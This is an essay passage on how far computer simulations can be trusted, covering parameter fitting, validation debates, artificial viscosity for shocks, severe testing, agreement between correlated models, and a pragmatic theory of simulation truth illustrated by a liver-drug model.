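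The first term describes repulsion and the second attraction, $\sigma$ is roughly the size of the atom, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the attraction. The sixth power has a good basis in quantum theory. According to Hasse and Lenhard's *Traveling With TARDIS*, John Lennard-Jones picked the twelfth power because doubling six was convenient for people who calculated with logarithm tables, and quantum chemists know that it describes repulsion poorly. The formula still works well because modellers fit $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ to data on argon, and the fitted values make up for the bad exponent and for other simplifications, such as treating the atoms only in pairs.

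The fitted values are therefore right only in combination with the errors they compensate for. To model larger molecules, researchers add terms for bending, twisting and electric charge. If they fit all the parameters together, a mistake in one shifts the others, even though each term looks like a separate, reusable part on paper. Hasse and Lenhard quote two chemists, Phillip Bowen and Norman Allinger, who warned in 1991 that for this reason parameters generally can't be moved from one such model to another. The problem has become harder to spot since about 1990, as researchers have increasingly downloaded packages instead of writing their own programs. They often don't know which data a downloaded model was fitted to, or how.

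A model may still succeed in new conditions. Hasse and Lenhard call success at a new temperature and pressure, or with a property that was not used in the fit, a "litmus test" of the model's physical content. But where there are no observations, users need to know the result before anyone can carry out the test.

Fitting a model to data can also hide errors in the program. Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Round Robin Study*, gave five experienced groups the same 24 tasks to solve with eight different programs. Each task specified a model of one of four simple hydrocarbons, with all its parameters, and asked for the density and energy of the liquid. The groups only had to calculate the properties of these models, not those of real hydrocarbons, so their answers should have agreed within the statistical error of the runs. In the first round, the densities for butane varied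 so widely that Lenhard, Stephan and Hasse (2024), in *The cost of prediction*, call them worthless as predictions. Most of the large differences came from simple mistakes such as mistyped values.

After several rounds of correction, the densities mostly agreed within 1%, though they often still differed by more than the statistical error. Schappals and colleagues were not surprised. They cite estimates of 2 to 70 mistakes per thousand lines of code, which would mean hundreds or thousands in a typical program of 100,000 lines, although most would not affect a given result. A 1% discrepancy is small enough for many purposes, but it matters for validation because modellers choose parameters by comparing a program's output with measurements. The parameters then compensate for that program's errors and may be slightly wrong in another program.

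Lenhard and colleagues conclude that the complicated procedures which make these simulations good at prediction also make them hard to reproduce. This is partly true, but later work suggests that some of the difficulty was avoidable. Craven, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Reproducibility and Replicability of Molecular Dynamics and Monte Carlo Simulations*, used shared software to set up the same model in different programs, and the resulting densities were consistent, although the programs could still share a mistake.

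Climate modellers have begun to use machine learning, which relies much more heavily on fitting, for processes such as cloud formation that are too small for their grids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh accepts that neural networks can approximate these processes but doubts that they are as reliable as components based on physical causes. Modellers could test this by leaving the strongest tropical cyclones out of a network's training data and then checking how well it forecasts them. They would have to score those storms separately, because strong cyclones are so rare that a network could get them badly wrong and still do well on average. A component based on physical equations could fail the same test, particularly if modellers had fitted its parameters to milder weather.

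### The argument against the word "validation"

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can validate a model of a natural system. They were worried about public decisions for which officials wanted assurance about conditions far in the future, such as whether to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The International Atomic Energy Agency had defined a validated model as one that provides "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system". Oreskes and her co-authors held that no comparison with data could show that a model meets this definition.

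Part of the argument is logical. If someone promises to stay at home and work on a paper when it rains, finding them at home with the paper does not prove that it is raining, since they may have stayed in for another reason. In the same way, a model's predictions may match the measurements without the model being true, because a different model could make the same predictions or two errors in the model could cancel. The rest concerns the model's inputs. Someone simulating groundwater needs to know how easily water passes through the rock everywhere in the region, but has measured this only in small samples at a few places, while a single grid cell may be kilometres wide.

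If the logical argument ruled out validation in the modest sense of "good enough for a stated purpose", it would also rule out validating Newton's laws, which engineers reasonably rely on even though nobody can prove them true by observation. Oreskes and colleagues allow that successful predictions confirm a model to some degree. They reply to people who settle for "adequate for a given purpose" that someone still has to show that the purpose, such as meeting a regulation, sets a high enough standard. That is a fair demand, but people can meet it by argument. Different meanings of "validation" may also explain some of the disagreement that Rykiel (1996) found among ecologists, some of whom considered validation essential and others impossible.

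Oreskes and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of how modellers test their models. A common procedure is to divide the data in two, adjust the model until it fits the first part, and then compare it with the second. The model usually fits the second part badly, so the modellers adjust it again. The second part is then no longer an independent test, because they have fitted the model to it too. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five models, including groundwater models, that researchers checked against what happened later. None had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, the modellers had used a record too short to cover the range of conditions that could occur.

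Five cases are too few to estimate how often such models fail, but they show that a good match with the past isn't enough. They also suggest a stricter test, in which modellers set some data aside and don't adjust the model after comparing it with them. Withholding the driest years or the strongest storms tests whether the model works beyond the conditions it was fitted to, while withholding data at random mostly tests it between those conditions. Passing the harder test still wouldn't show that the model works in more extreme conditions that nobody has observed.

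Another way to narrow the gap is to test parts of the model separately, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the strategies for cases where data on the whole system are sparse. Take the pendulum again, this time with air resistance. A one-metre pendulum released from 10° passes the lowest point at about 0.55 metres per second. Released from 170°, it passes at about 6.2 metres per second. Air resistance at such speeds grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is about 130 times stronger in the second case. Although the whole pendulum is untested at 170°, people can reproduce the conditions each part meets there. For example, they can measure the air resistance on the weight by putting it in a wind tunnel and blowing air past it at 6 metres per second.

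Testing the parts of a model separately works only if they behave the same way together as they do alone. An aircraft wing, for example, bends in the air flow, and the bending changes the flow, so tests of a stiff wing and of the metal on its own would not be enough. The separate tests also stop counting as evidence if modellers later readjust the parts until the whole model fits, because the new values may be compensating for errors elsewhere.

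### Can users judge the model and the computation separately?

In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss divide the question of reliability into verification and validation. They regard verification as purely mathematical, and they think validation raises the same questions for simulations as for models solved with pencil and paper. They conclude that simulations raise few new philosophical problems.

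Frigg and Reiss accept that scientists often don't answer the two questions separately, but instead compare the combined output of the model and program with whatever they know about the target system. But they think the questions are worth keeping apart, because the output can match the data through errors that cancel.

A wrong equation and an inaccurate numerical solution can together give nearly the right answer. The small-angle equation for a one-metre pendulum is wrong at 90°. Suppose it is solved with a standard scheme that averages the speeds and accelerations at the beginning and end of each step. With a step of half a second, which is much too long, this gives a period of 2.365 seconds, close to the true period of 2.368 seconds. A user who checked only the final result would think the simulation was accurate. With steps of a twentieth of a second, the computed period falls to 2.010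 seconds, which shows that the earlier agreement was luck. With half-second steps, the program would also have given 2.365 seconds at 170°, where the true period is about twice as long.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg replies that the two questions cannot be separated so cleanly in serious simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks modellers rarely validate their equations separately. They choose equations as a compromise between what best describes the system and what a computer can handle, and sometimes to cancel errors introduced by the grid. He takes his example from Lenhard, and it comes from the early history of weather simulation.

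In the 1950s the meteorologist Norman Phillips simulated the circulation of the atmosphere, and after a few simulated weeks the computed values grew out of control. According to an account from San José State University, shorter time steps could not fix this, and Phillips blamed aliasing. A grid cannot represent a wave shorter than two grid spacings. For instance, a wave four thirds of a spacing long has the same values at the grid points as a wave four spacings long, so the program treats the shorter wave as the longer one. Interacting winds keep producing shorter waves, and the program adds their effects to waves of the wrong length.

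Akio Arakawa later solved the problem by changing the grid formula for how winds carry the air's rotation so that total kinetic energy stayed constant. According to Lenhard, Arakawa assumed this to keep the computation stable, even though friction turns some of the real atmosphere's kinetic energy into heat. If so, it makes little sense to ask separately whether the equations were right and whether the program solved them, because Arakawa had changed the equations to suit the program.

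The example is less decisive than it looks, because the exact equations for frictionless flow in two dimensions also keep this energy constant. The older grid formula did not, so Arakawa's formula is closer to the original equations in that respect. A modeller can add friction as a separate term. Frigg and Reiss could therefore describe Arakawa's formula as a better mathematical treatment of the same model.

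Winsberg's case is stronger where modellers fit parameters on a coarse grid. If they adjust a formula for clouds until the simulated climate looks right, the fitted values may also be correcting for errors made by the grid. A finer grid can then make the results worse, just as shorter steps did with the pendulum. Hasse and Lenhard insist that nobody should tune grid spacings and similar settings to improve agreement with data, but following that rule doesn't solve the problem, because the model's parameters can still compensate for the grid's errors.

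The two sides agree more about untested conditions than about the general question. Frigg and Reiss concede that when a simulation works, its users may not know why, and that this makes the simulation much harder to extend to new conditions than a model with an exact solution. Nothing ensures that errors that cancel under familiar conditions will also cancel under new ones.

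## Grounds other than comparison: theory, proven techniques and agreement

When users cannot compare a simulation with its target system, they need another reason to believe it. The obvious one is the theory behind the equations, but modellers usually change that theory. *Simulated Experiments* (Winsberg, 2003) gives the example of a shock wave, an abrupt rise in pressure that travels faster than sound, hitting a bubble of another gas in air. Experimenters can photograph this in a laboratory, but a simulation can cover more starting conditions in more detail. The modeller begins with the Euler equations, which describe a gas that has no viscosity (internal friction) and conducts no heat. The processes in and around the shock occur over distances much too small for even the finest practical grid to resolve, so the modeller has to add something that the theory does not contain, and sometimes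 something that contradicts it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg had earlier described the reasoning behind such simulations as downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because it starts from an accepted theory and draws conclusions about a particular system, whereas philosophers of science had mostly studied how theories gain support. It is motley because the result also depends on fitted numbers, approximations, programming tricks, hardware and assumptions that the modeller knows are false. It is autonomous because comparing the result with observations cannot fully show whether it is right.

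If the reasoning were only downward, the result would deserve about as much belief as the theory and the starting data, but the motley additions prevent this. Physicists have good evidence for the Euler equations, but that evidence does not automatically extend to a simulation that combines them with a coarse grid and a deliberately false assumption. This is why Winsberg says simulation results are "not automatically reliable".

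Frigg and Reiss object that pencil-and-paper models have all three features too, and Winsberg replies that the combination is new. Their dispute makes little difference to reliability, but an objection from the philosopher Wendy Parker matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the description fits the physical sciences, where simulations usually start from theory, better than the social sciences. Users of Schelling's chessboard model, for instance, have no such theory to support it.

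A good theory can support a result in conditions that nobody has observed, partly because users can work out where the theory stops applying. In 1922 Richard Becker solved the Navier–Stokes equations for a flat shock. These equations add viscosity and heat conduction to the Euler equations. In his solution, the shock was about as thick as the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. But physicists derive the equations by assuming that the gas changes little over that distance, so Becker concluded that they could not be accurate inside a shock. According to Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning (2022), in *Artificial Viscosity*, simulations and laboratory measurements confirmed this more than fifty years later, showing that real shocks are twice as thick as the equations predict.

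### A false assumption that gives the right pressure

Artificial viscosity is Winsberg's best example of a false assumption that works. It goes back to the Manhattan Project, although the calculations there did not use it. In early 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann tried to compute blast waves by solving the ordinary equations with no special treatment of the shocks. The computed gas oscillated behind the shock, and von Neumann thought the oscillations represented real heat. Morgan and Archer (2021) report in *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods* that his test problems were air blasts with weak shocks. With strong shocks the oscillations were more violent than expected, and the physicist Rudolf Peierls showed that the method was valid only for weak shocks.

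Los Alamos turned to "shock-fitting", which treats the shock as a moving boundary and imposes the correct jump in pressure across it. This step was too complicated for the laboratory's punched-card machines, so people did it on desk calculators and inserted the results by hand. Peierls had already suggested an alternative in a letter to von Neumann in March 1944, which was to assume a viscosity far greater than the real one, so that the jump would become a slope gentle enough for the grid. Robert Richtmyer worked this out in 1948. The first trial, which Irene Stegun seems to have calculated by hand, took fewer than twenty steps.

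Richtmyer's method adds a fictitious pressure $q$ to the real pressure $p$:

$$q=c\,\rho\,(\Delta x)^2\left(\frac{du}{dx}\right)^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the gas, $u$ is its speed, $\Delta x$ is the width of a grid cell, and $c$ is a number the user chooses, usually about 2. The value of $q$ is tiny where the speed changes gradually and large in a shock.

To see why this works, imagine travelling with the shock, so that gas flows in at speed $u_1$ and leaves at a lower speed $u_2$. The same mass $m=\rho u$ crosses each square metre every second, and because momentum is conserved, $p+q+mu$ has the same value everywhere. Well ahead of the shock and well behind it, the speed is constant, so $q$ is zero. Comparing the two places gives

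$$p_2-p_1=m\,(u_1-u_2)$$

The fictitious pressure has dropped out, and it drops out of the energy equation in the same way. So it doesn't affect the pressure, density or temperature behind a steady shock, or the shock's speed. A shock that travels through air at three times the speed of sound multiplies the pressure by 10.3 and the density by 3.9, whatever the value of $c$.

The value of $c$ does determine the thickness of the shock. Solving the same equations for the region in between gives a thickness of

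$$W=\pi\,\Delta x\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\gamma+1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. With $c=2$ this is 4.1 cells, however strong the shock. If the cells are a centimetre wide, the simulated shock is about four centimetres thick, while a real one of this strength in ordinary air is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The simulation is wrong about the inside of the shock by a factor of tens of thousands, and right about the gas on either side. Winsberg calls this kind of success reliability without truth.

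Later work suggests that the assumption may not be entirely false. A program stores only one average speed for each cell. If half the gas in a cell moves at 10 metres per second and half at 20, the average speed is 15, and its square is 225, but the average of the squares is 250. The flow of momentum depends on the squares, so a program that uses the average speed misses part of it. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning describe how averaging the Navier–Stokes equations over a cell produces an extra term that makes up for such losses and has the same form as Richtmyer's $q$.

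The match is imperfect. With the definitions they give, the averaged equations have a coefficient of ¼, whereas users set it to about 2. The averaging also does not support a second term, proportional to $du/dx$ itself, which Rolf Landshoff added in 1955 to suppress the remaining oscillations. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning consider Landshoff's derivation substantially incorrect, but his test runs were convincing and the term is still in use. Winsberg's description therefore still holds for Landshoff's term at least.

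### Whether a good record carries over

Winsberg thinks modelling techniques become credible much as laboratory instruments do, through long use in which people compare the results with theory and with known experiments. He takes the idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that experimental methods often survive when the theories around them change. Hacking called such methods "self-vindicating", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the word can mislead if it suggests that techniques become trustworthy just by being used. A record of use is evidence that a technique is reliable only if the technique could have failed and people would have noticed.

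Von Neumann's first method had a record of that kind. It gave good approximations for weak shocks but failed when people moved on to strong ones. Artificial viscosity has a far longer record, but it has also failed on new problems. William Noh, of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, studied shocks that bounce off a wall and found that programs using artificial viscosity leave the gas beside the wall too hot. The argument above does not rule this out, because it assumes a steady shock with undisturbed gas on both sides, and a shock that is just turning round at a wall is not steady. Noh showed that the error is already present in the equations once they include $q$, so a better way of solving them would not remove it. Programmers now use his problem as a standard test.

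Noh found another failure on grids with cells of different sizes. The method spreads a shock over a fixed number of cells, so the shock thickens as it moves from small cells into large ones. It is then no longer steady, and the jump in pressure can be wrong even if the program conserves mass, momentum and energy exactly.

Some versions of the method fail in a way that refining the grid would not reveal. In *Convergence Properties of Finite-Difference Hydrodynamics Schemes in the Presence of Shocks*, Kimoto and Chernoff tested a version that tracks the gas's internal energy instead of its total energy. As the cells became smaller, its results converged to demonstrably wrong solutions.

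These failures suggest that an explanation of why a technique works is a better guide to new problems than the length of its record. Someone who knows why artificial viscosity works can check, without any observations, whether a new problem has steady shocks and even cells, and whether the inside of the shock matters. It matters, for example, if the gas contains fuel that ignites above a certain temperature. Real gas crosses a strong shock in roughly a billionth of a second. In a simulation with centimetre cells, the gas spends tens of millionths of a second at temperatures between those on either side of the shock, so the program can ignite the fuel inside the smeared shock and move the flame at the wrong speed. Fifty years of success with gases that do not burn would be poor evidence that the technique works in this case.

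Many techniques lack such an explanation. Users often choose the two viscosity coefficients by trial and error. They can then judge only whether the new problem resembles the old ones, which is a matter of opinion when the new conditions are extreme. Credentials also help little when two well-made simulations disagree. Fields (2014), in *When Simulations Conflict*, argues that Winsberg's principles of model-building are not enough to establish the results in such cases.

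### Asking how else the result could have arisen

A technique's credentials belong to all its uses, but users want to know whether to believe one result. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, approaches this with the work of Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics. According to Mayo (2004), data are evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book of that name, expresses severity as a probability. In simplified form, for a hypothesis $H$ it is

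$$P(\text{the test would have given a worse fit with }H\mid H\text{ is false})$$

Parker applies this to simulations. A result supports a hypothesis if the simulation would probably not have produced it were the hypothesis false.

Suppose the hypothesis is that Newton's laws make the lightest star escape in more than half of three-star encounters of some specified kind. A user simulates 10,000 of these encounters with random starting positions, and the lightest star escapes in 5,200. If the true share were half or less, a result at least this high would occur by chance in only about one in 30,000 such sets of simulations. The hypothesis has therefore passed a severe test against one error, mistaking chance for a real effect.

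The simulation's result has not passed a severe test against a programming slip that swaps the labels of two stars. With that slip, the same run would attribute the 5,200 escapes to the wrong star, and simulating more encounters would not reveal the mistake. The user can catch some mistakes of this sort by giving all three stars the same mass and choosing their positions in the same way, since each star should then escape in about a third of the encounters. A test is severe only with respect to particular errors, and Mayo lists the main kinds as mistakes about chance, parameter values, causes and the assumptions behind an experiment.

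The criterion is harder to apply when the hypothesis is about the world. A telescope image would change if the stars were different, but a program has no contact with them and would print the same numbers. So it may seem that no simulation without data could test anything severely.

Users can judge a simulation's result by drawing on evidence that people already have. If the equations and starting conditions are accurate enough and the calculation is sound, the hypothesis that the simulation supports is true. If the hypothesis is false, at least one of these is at fault, so the user can ask how likely it is that earlier tests would have missed the fault. Parker (2022), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, describes simulation results as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that people have collected other evidence about the hypothesis. The observations behind the equations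 support the hypothesis, and the simulation shows what those observations imply. This can still be new knowledge for someone who could not have worked out the implications otherwise.

Winsberg's bubble example shows what a user can test. Suppose a simulation shows a shock at twenty times the speed of sound rolling a helium bubble in air into a ring-shaped vortex, and nobody has tried the experiment. The square cells of the grid could cause the vortex, which the user can test by rotating the grid and making it finer. The artificial viscosity could also cause it, in which case changing $c$ or switching to shock-fitting should change the vortex. The user can also fill the simulated bubble with ordinary air. A flat shock in uniform air produces no rotation, so any vortex that remains must come from the program.

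The model's physics may also be wrong. At this speed the simple gas law gives a temperature of more than 20,000 degrees behind the shock in air, and air molecules break apart well below that. The calculation alone shows that the gas law is wrong here. The user can add the break-up of molecules to the model, using values chemists have measured in other experiments, and see whether the vortex still appears.

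A list of this kind cannot include a process nobody has thought of, so the user cannot calculate an overall probability of error. Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, considers numerical errors a threat to the reliability of astrophysics simulations, even though scientists understand some of the sources of these errors well. The more people know about how such a program can go wrong, the closer a user can get to a severe test.

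Even so, the criterion is more demanding than common practice. Parker complains that evaluation often consists of "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data". In *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation* (2008), Parker argues that all the strategies the philosopher Allan Franklin found experimenters using to build confidence in their results have counterparts in simulation. Several of them together may still not justify belief. Parker gives a special place to the "Sherlock Holmes" strategy of eliminating possible errors until only the hypothesis is left.

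It also matters whether users choose their settings before or after seeing the results. Mayo (2025) blames much of the current trouble in statistics on researchers having so much freedom in their methods that they easily find impressive but spurious effects. A user who tries thirty combinations of grid and viscosity and reports the one with the clearest vortex has the same problem, because this procedure would probably have produced a vortex even if the real flow had none.

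### When several models agree

Another way to look for errors is to build several models with different assumptions and see whether they give the same result. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), describes this as a search for a result that many models share, followed by a search for the common structure that produces it. His main example comes from ecology. Let $V$ be the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, with

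$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-aVP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=abVP-mP$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ measures how often predators catch prey, and $b$ how well they turn food into offspring. The two numbers balance at $V=m/(ab)$ and $P=r/a$. With $r=1$, $m=0.5$, $a=0.02$ and $b=0.5$, there are 50 of each.

If a poison kills both species at a rate of 0.25, $r$ falls to 0.75 and $m$ rises to 0.75, so the balance shifts to 75 prey and 37.5 predators. The poison has increased the number of prey. This might happen only because the model is very simple, so a modeller can add a limit on the prey's food, with enough for 200 prey. With this limit, the poison lowers the number of predators from 37.5 to 18.75 and still raises the number of prey from 50 to 75.

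Both models, however, assume that only food and death limit the number of predators. If the modeller adds a term $-0.04P^2$ to the first model's predator equation to represent predators fighting over nesting sites, the poison lowers the number of prey from 250 to 225. The prey still increase relative to the predators, whose numbers fall by a quarter. So the prey's relative gain is more robust than the rise in their numbers, and a modeller would not have learned this from any number of models without the extra term.

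Weisberg accepts that the analysis establishes a conditional statement: if a system has the common structure, it will tend to show the result. Showing that real predators and prey have that structure requires evidence from outside the models. In *Robust Simulations* (2007), Ryan Muldoon used robustness to defend simulations against two complaints, that they are too complicated to check and that nothing shows they represent reality. The defence is better against the first complaint. If programmers write the same model independently in several ways and get the same answer, a coding mistake is unlikely to explain it, but the model may still be a bad one.

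How much the agreement is worth depends on how far the models share their errors. Suppose that $n$ models each estimate the same quantity, and that each estimate has an error with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. One can picture each error as a part that all the models share plus a part of its own, and then $\rho$ is the shared part's proportion of the variance. Averaging the estimates adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, and divides the total by $n^2$:

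$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

More models reduce the second term inside the brackets but not the first. For twenty models with $\sigma^2=1$, the results are as follows.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent models | How many times too small the apparent error is |
|---|---|---|---|
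| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 (correct) |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 1.1 | 13.5 |

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging twenty models reduces the error less than averaging two independent ones. The last column shows the result of estimating the error of the mean from the scatter of the models, as if they were independent. Shared errors do not contribute to the scatter, because they move every model in the same direction. Models that have more in common therefore agree more closely, and their agreement exaggerates their accuracy more.

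Models share errors for several reasons. Research groups copy code from one another or download the same package. They fit parameters to the same measurements, so a fault in the measurements affects every model. They also leave out the same processes, either because nobody knows about them or because everyone's computers are too slow to simulate them.

Sometimes the connection between methods is hard to see. In the 1970s programmers developed "non-oscillatory" methods for shocks, which prevent false oscillations without adding any artificial viscosity. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning report that the equations several of these methods really solve contain a term of the same quadratic form as Richtmyer's, so the methods are a less independent check on Richtmyer's than they appear. Agreement between the two approaches is still some evidence against coding mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that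 the smearing does no harm. Shock-fitting would be a more independent check on the effect of smearing because it does not smear the shock, although it relies on the same theory of gases.

Models are therefore independent only if they go wrong for different reasons, which different authors and programming languages do not guarantee. Where known answers exist, users can estimate how correlated the models' errors are by checking whether the models tend to miss in the same direction. The estimate may not hold in untested territory, because a process that every model omits can hardly matter in familiar conditions yet cause the largest error in new ones. Users can still look for assumptions that all the models share and change them. If twenty climate models use the same formula for clouds, users will learn more about the formula's effect by replacing it in one model than by adding a twenty-first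 model that uses it.

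## The pragmatic view: trust based on success in practice

The pragmatic view bases trust in a simulation on what people manage to do with its results, whereas theory, proven techniques and agreement between models all serve to show that the results are close to the facts. If engineers design bridges with a simulation and the bridges stand, then on this view they have as good a reason to trust it as anyone could ask for.

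The German philosophers Hubig and Kaminski (2017) work out this view in the most detail, in *Outlines of a Pragmatic Theory of Truth and Error in Computer Simulation*. They point out that people who praise simulations as high-performing forecasting instruments mean two different things, that the forecasts match what happens and that the instruments help people achieve their purposes. They complain that writers on verification and validation discuss at length when a simulation counts as true, but never what "true" means. They argue that a theory of truth based on practical success suits simulations better than one based on matching the facts or on consistency.

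### From a mouse's liver to a patient's dose

Their main example comes from medicine. People break down drugs at different speeds, so a normal dose may kill a patient whose liver works slowly and do little for one whose liver works fast. A German project, the Virtual Liver Network, set out to simulate the organ well enough to make better forecasts. According to Fraunhofer MEVIS, a Bremen institute that did much of the work, the network had 70 research groups and 43 million euros over five years. The researchers divided a mouse's liver into 50,000 blocks. Hubig and Kaminski say each block had 3,000 cells, which makes 150 million in all.

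Hubig and Kaminski use the liver project to distinguish models *of* something from models *for* something. A model of something represents a familiar domain, as a street plan represents a city. A model for something is used to transfer knowledge from one domain to another that is unfamiliar. The same object can be both: a VW Beetle is a model of its production series, and in a wind tunnel it is also a model for how air flows round a car in traffic. In the liver project, the mouse's liver is a model for the human liver, and the simulation is a model of the mouse's liver. The finished simulation is meant to be a model for dosing people. Researchers can check it against mouse livers, but its use in patients also depends on whether the findings carry over from mice to humans.

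The original work contains more such steps. Schwen, Krauss and colleagues (2014), in *Spatio-Temporal Simulation of First Pass Drug Perfusion in the Liver*, scanned one mouse and found too few blood vessels for a stable simulation, so they used an algorithm to add plausible finer branches. For the antibiotic spiramycin, they based their model's structure on data from monkeys and adjusted its parameters to data from mice that had swallowed the drug. They compared the simulation with measurements on an isolated liver. The simulation disagreed with the measurements during the first 15 minutes, but after the drug supply stopped, the drug left the simulated liver at about the measured rate. Schwen and colleagues call this a prediction, although they had changed two permeabilities to suit the experiment's unusually high flow rate.

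So the simulation had partly passed a test on a liver in a laboratory. Nobody had tried using it to choose a patient's dose, the task that makes it interesting to Hubig and Kaminski, so it had neither succeeded nor failed at that. MEVIS said at the time that its researchers could "in principle" apply it to a human liver.

### A chain of transfers

Hubig and Kaminski describe a simulation as a series of transfers from one kind of representation to the next, which engineers call the simulation pipeline. The table lists their seven steps as they apply to the liver simulation, and what they think users want from each.

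| Step | In the liver simulation | What users want |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | Vessels carry a drug into tissue that behaves like a sponge | Effects that people can reproduce and control |
| Mathematical model | Equations for flow, exchange and breakdown | Enough accuracy for a complex system |
| Numerical model | A grid and short time steps | Cells small enough to keep the effect and large enough to compute |
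| Code | A program in C++ | Something practicable |
| Run | Concentrations of the drug over time | Believable behaviour, after some adjustment |
| Visualisation | Coloured images of the liver | Pictures quick and clear enough to work with |
| Forecast | How a fatty or damaged liver handles the drug | A basis for improving a real system |

An eighth step turns the forecast into a plan of action, such as a dose. At this step, users want to be sure the action will work.

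Hubig and Kaminski doubt that "pipeline" is the right word, because users keep going back to earlier steps. Schwen and colleagues also went back, changing their physical model because of a numerical difficulty. They removed or merged very short vessels, which would have forced the program to take extremely small time steps. According to Hubig and Kaminski, users judge the result of each step by whether it serves their aims, not by comparing it with the facts.

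### The argument and its weak step

The case for the pragmatic view can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can check a simulation against reality only in part.
2. A simulation is an approximation, so people have to ask whether it comes close enough, not whether it matches.
3. What counts as close enough depends on the purpose.
4. Therefore success in practice sets the standard for judging a simulation.

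Hubig and Kaminski support the claim about partial checks by saying that nobody with complete data would need a simulation. This is a little too strong, since people also simulate well-measured events to find out what caused them, though even then they want to know what would have happened otherwise, which nobody has measured. Hubig and Kaminski also warn that a simulation that is accurate where people have checked it may not be accurate elsewhere, particularly if it has been fitted to data. They add that users can only compare a representation with another representation, such as a table of measurements, and never with reality itself. That is true of all science, so it is not a reason to adopt a different theory of truth for simulations.

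The claim about approximation holds wherever a program replaces continuous space or time with a grid, which Schelling's chessboard model does not do. But the error in an approximation can have a definite size even if nobody has a use for the approximation yet. The small-angle formula for the pendulum, for example, is 15% wrong at 90°. Users can often estimate such errors without waiting for practical success. In a convergence test, Schwen and colleagues varied the number of vessel endings in their simulation and found that fewer endings changed the results noticeably, while more only added to the computing time.

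The dependence on purpose is hard to dispute, and Hamming's Mars trainer also illustrated it. The last step is flawed, because a purpose determines how much error is acceptable but not how much error there is.

Suppose a doctor gives a drug continuously by drip. Its level in the blood settles when the liver removes the drug as fast as the drip supplies it. If $R$ is the drip rate in milligrams per hour and $K$ is the volume of blood that the liver clears of the drug per hour, the level is $R/K$. The doctor wants 15 milligrams per litre and relies on a simulated clearance $K_{\text{sim}}$, so the drip rate is $15K_{\text{sim}}$ and the actual level is

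$$C=15\,\frac{K_{\text{sim}}}{K_{\text{true}}}$$

If a drug is safe and effective at any level between 10 and 20, the treatment succeeds as long as the simulated clearance is within 33% of the true one. If a second drug is safe and effective only between 14 and 16, the simulation has to be within about 7%. Overestimating the clearance by 25% gives a level of 18.75 for either drug, which is fine for the first but dangerous for the second. A doctor who has successfully treated a hundred patients with the first drug has learned that the simulation's error is usually below 33%, but that does not justify using the simulation for the second drug.

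### Does success make a result true?

Defenders and critics of the pragmatic view can easily confuse three claims. The first is that success is evidence of a simulation's reliability, as it was for the doctor. The second is that success makes a result true. The third is that we should trust the modellers and their practices, whatever we think of the simulation. Someone can accept any of these without the others.

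Hubig and Kaminski defend the claim about truth. They define success as a standardised effect that other people can reproduce, so they do not hold that a belief is true for anyone who finds it useful. In their view, a true claim gives people an "ability to get something done" where they were stuck before, provided they set things up correctly. Le Verrier's lucky prediction of Neptune would therefore not count as a success in this sense.

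Repeatable success with a false assumption is a harder case for the pragmatic view. Hubig and Kaminski mention medical simulations that treat body tissue as water with a damping factor and still help doctors plan how to break up stones with shock waves. They also cite artificial viscosity, and say that more than 50 years of success have justified its use. But a program that uses it makes a shock wave far thicker than the real one, so the program's success does not make the thickness it computes correct.

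A pragmatist can answer that nobody uses the thickness for anything, and that an engineer who used it to calculate when a fuel ignites would soon fail. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the claim about the thickness was false before any engineer tried. If truth depends on the successes people have actually had, the claim was not yet true or false. If truth depends on what would succeed if somebody tried, the claim was false all along, because of what the gas is like. On this second view, past successes are only evidence of truth, and users still have to find out whether that evidence applies to their own problem. Only the second view helps with untested conditions, and in practice it differs little from the ordinary view that a simulation gets its target system right or wrong.

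### Deciding when the result may be wrong

Hubig and Kaminski acknowledge limits to their theory of truth. Astrophysicists cannot act on the stars they simulate, so "success of action" has no meaning there. In other fields, moral or economic reasons rule out the necessary trials. They also concede that the theory cannot yet be applied to "creative" simulations, which explore situations that do not exist yet. Even an established record of success holds only if other things are equal, and may not carry over to an atypical patient or situation.

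For these cases they propose a theory of how people should make decisions when a result may be wrong. They sort possible errors in three ways, which gives eight kinds of case. First, the simulation may calculate probabilities or, like the creative ones, open up possibilities that nobody can calculate. Second, the error may be a false alarm about something that never happens or a false assurance that something won't happen. Third, the resulting loss, including missed opportunities, may be large or small.

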